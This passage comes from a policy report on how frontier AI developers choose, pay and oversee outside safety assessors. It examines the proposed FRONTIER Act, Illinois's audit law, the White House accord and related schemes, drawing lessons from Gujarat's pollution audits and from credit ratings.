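Public agencies may also lack skilled staff. Gujarat had turned to private auditors because its own inspections seemed to be failing. A former head of the pollution board in Bihar, another Indian state, told Mongabay India that staffing remains a severe constraint. The shortage could be worse in AI, where developers can offer the same specialists far more money. An agency could hire private assessors for particular tests, as long as it chose and paid them.

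Political pressure is harder to fix. A government may want its country's developers to stay ahead, or may use their models in its own departments. Rubio-Licht wrote in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (September 2026) that the Trump administration had made clear it did not believe AI posed the kinds of risk the industry was warning about. Leaders who hold that view can cut an examiner's budget without interfering with its reports. A government could also use examinations to punish a developer it dislikes.

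Under India's 2025 environment audit rules, an official's report prevails over an independent auditor's if the two conflict. According to LiveLaw, officials must give written reasons and get a senior officer's approval. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the audit should instead stand unless there is evidence of a conflict of interest, a procedural irregularity or a material error. For AI, a government could also publish both verdicts so that outsiders can see when officials have overruled an assessor.

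### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The stockbrokers fund it, and the SEC supervises it. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's summary of a CNN report.

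An industry body like FINRA could pay specialists well and apply the same tests to every member, so a developer couldn't get an easier test by changing assessors. But if the members control its board, they can agree on an easier test for everyone, or write standards that suit large companies and keep out smaller rivals. FINRA has a government regulator above it, and an AI body without one would be much easier for its members to control.

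In the same month, Elon Musk called for leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and plenty of reason to look for faults. But they would also gain from delaying a competitor's release, and two companies that test each other can agree to exchange mild reports.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including a duty to fix the problems the testers find. The Gujarat results support this, since plants with little to fear from the regulator barely reduced their pollution. A standards body that could block a release would have far more influence than one that only published scores, but that would also give developers far more reason to try to control it.

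### Would a lottery pick the wrong specialist?

Random assignment could send a cybersecurity firm to judge whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Franken's amendment dealt with this problem in credit ratings by having the board approve agencies separately for each type of financial security. An agency could also turn down a job if it explained why in writing.

There are so few AI assessors that a lottery limited to those with the relevant expertise may not add much randomness. Suppose three of four assessors pass an unsafe model 20% of the time, and the fourth is lenient and passes it 60% of the time. A developer that can choose will pick the lenient one. If a lottery includes all four, the unsafe model's chance of passing falls to 30%. If the assessment requires knowledge of biology and only two assessors have it, including the lenient one, the chance is 40%.

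Choosing at random from a smaller pool of assessors may still be worthwhile, because an assessor that doesn't understand biology could miss the problem. But a smaller pool makes back-checks more important, since the appointing body needs to find out which assessor is lenient and stop using it.

An expert could match assessors to models more precisely than a lottery, but a developer could then lobby the expert. As a compromise, experts could decide which assessors are qualified before anyone knows which model is coming, with the final choice made by lottery. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where a checker needs time to learn about the client, and longer assignments would suit assessments of AI developers too.

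### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an assessor's independence from 0 to 3 instead of just calling it independent or not. One of their scales concerns who controls the assessor:

| Grade | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 0 | The people or AI system under review assess themselves |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation does the work |
| 2 | The developer engages and pays a separate organisation |
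| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the assessor, which has enforceable rights of access |

Accenture's paid work for Anthropic fits grade 2. METR is harder to place because it takes no payment from Anthropic, but it doesn't reach grade 3 while Anthropic decides whether to give it access. Assessors paid from a voluntary pooled fund would also fall short of grade 3 if developers could refuse them access. Government examiners with legal powers would reach grade 3, as would an insurer's assessor if the law or the policy guaranteed access. A standards body controlled by its members would be closer to grade 2, whatever its formal status.

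Two other scales cover whether the assessor's AI tools share technology with the model under test, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a government-appointed assessor would get 0 if it used the developer's own model to search for faults, since that model may have the same blind spots as the model under test.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled how often an audit would find and report a fault that the developer's own system had missed. In the model, with unrelated technology and secure records, an outside firm paid by the developer found and reported 77% of the hardest kinds of fault, and a regulator's appointee 86%. The gap is small because they assumed, without measuring it, that the developer-paid firm would report 90% of the faults it found and the appointee would report all of them.

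The Gujarat figures suggest a much larger gap. If the paid firm reported only 35% of what it found and the appointee reported 86%, the model's results would be about 30% and 74%. That probably exaggerates the benefit for AI, because many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped the measurements. The 86% also reflects back-checks and accuracy payments, as well as independent appointment.

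## Which of these rules do AI laws, bills and pledges contain?

As of December 2026, no American law had forced a frontier AI developer to hire an outside assessor. Illinois passed a law in July that will require outside audits from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would go further. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

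Under all of these, the developer would choose and pay its own assessor. The FRONTIER Act has two columns because it contains two separate checks.

| | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Illinois audit | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Bill | Law, with audits from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer | Developer |
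| Who pays | Developer | Developer, but not according to the result | Developer, but not according to the result | Developer |
| Who sees the report first | Developer and government together | Developer | Developer | Developer's board committee |
| Limits on dismissal | None | None | None | None |
| Rotation | None | None | None | None |
| Publication | Redacted report within 30 days | Redacted report within 30 days | Redacted report within 30 days | No commitment |
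| Assessor's liability | Immune over catastrophic harm, with one exception; can lose its licence | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule |

### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House had only referred it to two committees by early September, so its terms may still change.

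Under the bill, a "large" developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million of revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending, must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

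The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year.

The rule on pay doesn't cover IVOs. Instead, the bill requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest. Those rules must ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry", although that industry would pay the IVOs' fees.

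### Who reads the IVO's report, and when

An IVO must report at least every six months and can decide to report more often. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so a developer can't keep a finished report from the government.

The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix. The IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also explain its redactions. If the Under Secretary or a participating attorney general thinks the redactions are excessive, the Under Secretary can read the full text and decide whether the law allows them.

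If an IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must say so in a new report within seven days. A law firm ordinarily has no duty to update an opinion letter. An IVO that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days and, after a fuller review, for renewable periods of 90 days.

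These provisions would make it much harder to hide or delay an unfavorable report. An IVO must also disclose any significant limits on its scope or access, which would help readers notice a narrow examination. But the bill doesn't stop a developer from discussing a draft with the IVO and pressing for changes before the IVO submits it.

### Which IVO would a developer pick?

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and notes that each very large developer would retain "a licensed IVO of its choice". He expects competition to reward good work because developers won't want a slow, incompetent or expensive IVO. However, developers may also not want a strict IVO.

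IVOs could differ greatly in strictness. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Suppose a model offers $50 billion of benefits and could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of the accident at 1% calculates an expected loss of $10 billion and passes the model. Another puts the chance at 10%, for an expected loss of $100 billion, and rejects it. Both may be honest and licensed, and a developer that knows their methods can predict their decisions before hiring either.

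Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, praises the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods. But Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be one IVO or a competitive market, and suggests that competition fits voluntary certification better than compulsory assessment of catastrophic risks. With a single IVO, developers couldn't shop for a more lenient one, but they would have no alternative if its work was poor.

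The bill also lets a developer replace its IVO at any time, and nobody has to report or explain the dismissal. The Under Secretary would eventually learn of the change, because the developer must name its IVO after each assessment, but not necessarily the reason for it. If the developer had asked several other IVOs for their likely views and hired none of them, the Under Secretary might never find out. Listed American companies must disclose more than this when they change financial auditors.

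Some developers could avoid the IVO requirement. King points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before earning any revenue and still not count as very large, because the bill requires both research spending and revenue.

### Would the threat of losing a licence be enough?

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if they find that models the IVO verified were not adequately safeguarded. The IVO can keep its licence only if it shows that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. The Under Secretary doesn't have to wait for an accident or prove that the IVO was careless.

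This gives IVOs a good reason to put bad news in writing. It may also encourage them to report every minor weakness in case one turns out to matter, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

The threat works only if someone discovers the bad sign-off. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, a form of back-check. But unlike the Gujarat experiment, the bill sets no minimum share of work to recheck. It also allows the Under Secretary to have the developer obtain the second assessment, which could let the developer choose the back-checker too.

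An IVO's financial incentive to be honest also depends on how many clients it has. In the earlier liability example, yielding was worth $1.5 million to the assessor. An IVO that loses its licence also loses its other clients, each worth $3 million in future fees. The table shows how likely exposure must be before honesty is more profitable than yielding, with and without damages of ten times the $1 million annual fee.

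| Other clients | Loss of licence only | Loss of licence and $10 million of damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 7% |

Few developers are very large, so an IVO may have only one or two other clients. Losing its licence would then be a weak deterrent by itself. The risk of paying damages would add a lot of deterrence, but the bill removes most of that risk.

### The immunity clause

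Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill protects a licensed IVO from all claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed becomes real. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of this term from a law that protects makers of emergency medicines, and that definition sets a stricter test than recklessness.

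Victims must prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", while most civil cases require only that a claim is more likely true than not. They also can't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance can't be held liable.

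Suppose an IVO deliberately conceals a fault, and criminals use the model in a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage to property but injures nobody. The property owners couldn't sue the IVO. If people had died, their families could sue, but they could see the IVO's files only after producing strong evidence of what it knew.

The clause seems to leave smaller accidents to ordinary law. An IVO might therefore be sued over $900 million of damage but not over $1.1 billion.

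The bill separately forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything important in a report. But its fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the IVO rules apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence, and other laws against deceiving the government might apply.

The best argument for immunity is that few organisations may do the work without it. Even a groundless lawsuit could ruin a small IVO, and insurance may be hard to find. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank analysis, insurers can't price the risk properly because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The analysis adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Checkers have turned down a legal role before, when rating agencies refused expert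 liability in 2010.

Victims could also still sue the developer, which gets no immunity under the clause.

The argument against the clause is that the law could protect IVOs from ruin by capping damages, without shielding them from almost every claim. Lawsuits can also bring out documents showing what a checker knew, and the clause would block most of those lawsuits early.

The clause is also lopsided because it covers claims that follow a disaster, which usually means the IVO was too lenient, but not a developer's claim that a mistaken refusal delayed a release and cost it sales. Unless the contract rules out that second kind of claim, an IVO facing a close decision would face less legal risk from passing the model than from refusing it.

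It is uncertain how much deterrence the immunity would remove. Enron's law firms had no such protection, yet they paid little compared with investors' losses. But courts could treat AI assessors differently, and the clause would prevent them from doing so.

### Illinois checks developers against their own frameworks

The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has almost the same audit provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The bill forbids financial interests between developer and auditor, and auditor pay that depends on the audit's result.

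The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to Levi and colleagues, the developer sets its own danger thresholds, so it can make the audit easier by promising less. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

Another weakness of the Illinois law is that state officials receive the same sort of redacted report as the public, so they can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary the full text of anything the developer redacted.

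The law also makes a favourable audit more valuable to the client. If an auditor reports violations, the state attorney general can use the report to seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A strict auditor could therefore cost its client money, and the client decides whether to rehire it.

California and New York, the other two states with frontier safety laws, don't require an audit, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on theirs. A developer covered only by the California and New York laws can avoid an unwelcome audit by not commissioning one.

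The FRONTIER Act might end the Illinois audits before they begin, because it would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose new duties on developers in this area. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three state laws as examples of what this clause targets. The Act would replace the Illinois audits with a similar federal audit, though for a slightly different group of developers.

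### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work. A committee of independent directors receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

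The companies set deadlines in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each would hire an outside auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each would also have minimum internal standards for its technical controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

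A company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. It could then adjust the standards to what it expects the auditor to find.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could gain from the qualifications and accreditation that Desai recommends. But the criticism doesn't depend on Desai's motives, because the accord's loose terms would let a company hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish nothing.

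### Certificates that help developers in court

Some states have tried to encourage assessment, rather than require it, by offering legal protection. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability for harm if they met the standards of a state-accredited private organisation. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model.

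A certificate of this kind, like a tax opinion that removes a penalty, can be worth buying even if the examination was poor. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. Complete protection would be worth $20 million to it on average, and a certificate that halved its chance of losing would be worth $10 million. Five limited assessments might cost only $3 million.

If Connecticut approves all five IVOs, a developer could try them one after another. In the earlier five-assessor example, an unsafe model had a 67% chance of passing at least once this way. The Connecticut approach is safer than a complete shield because a court can still examine the basis for the certificate. But the court might not know to ask about refusals unless developers had to disclose them.

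### The European code of practice

The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act sets out when developers need an independent assessment, according to Koivula and Tlaie. Limiting the duty to particular situations avoids unnecessary work, but a developer that wants to escape scrutiny can then argue that its model doesn't need an assessment, instead of looking for a lenient assessor. New York employers could similarly decide that the city's audit law didn't cover their hiring tools.

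Requiring more assessments doesn't by itself make assessors independent. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they examine.
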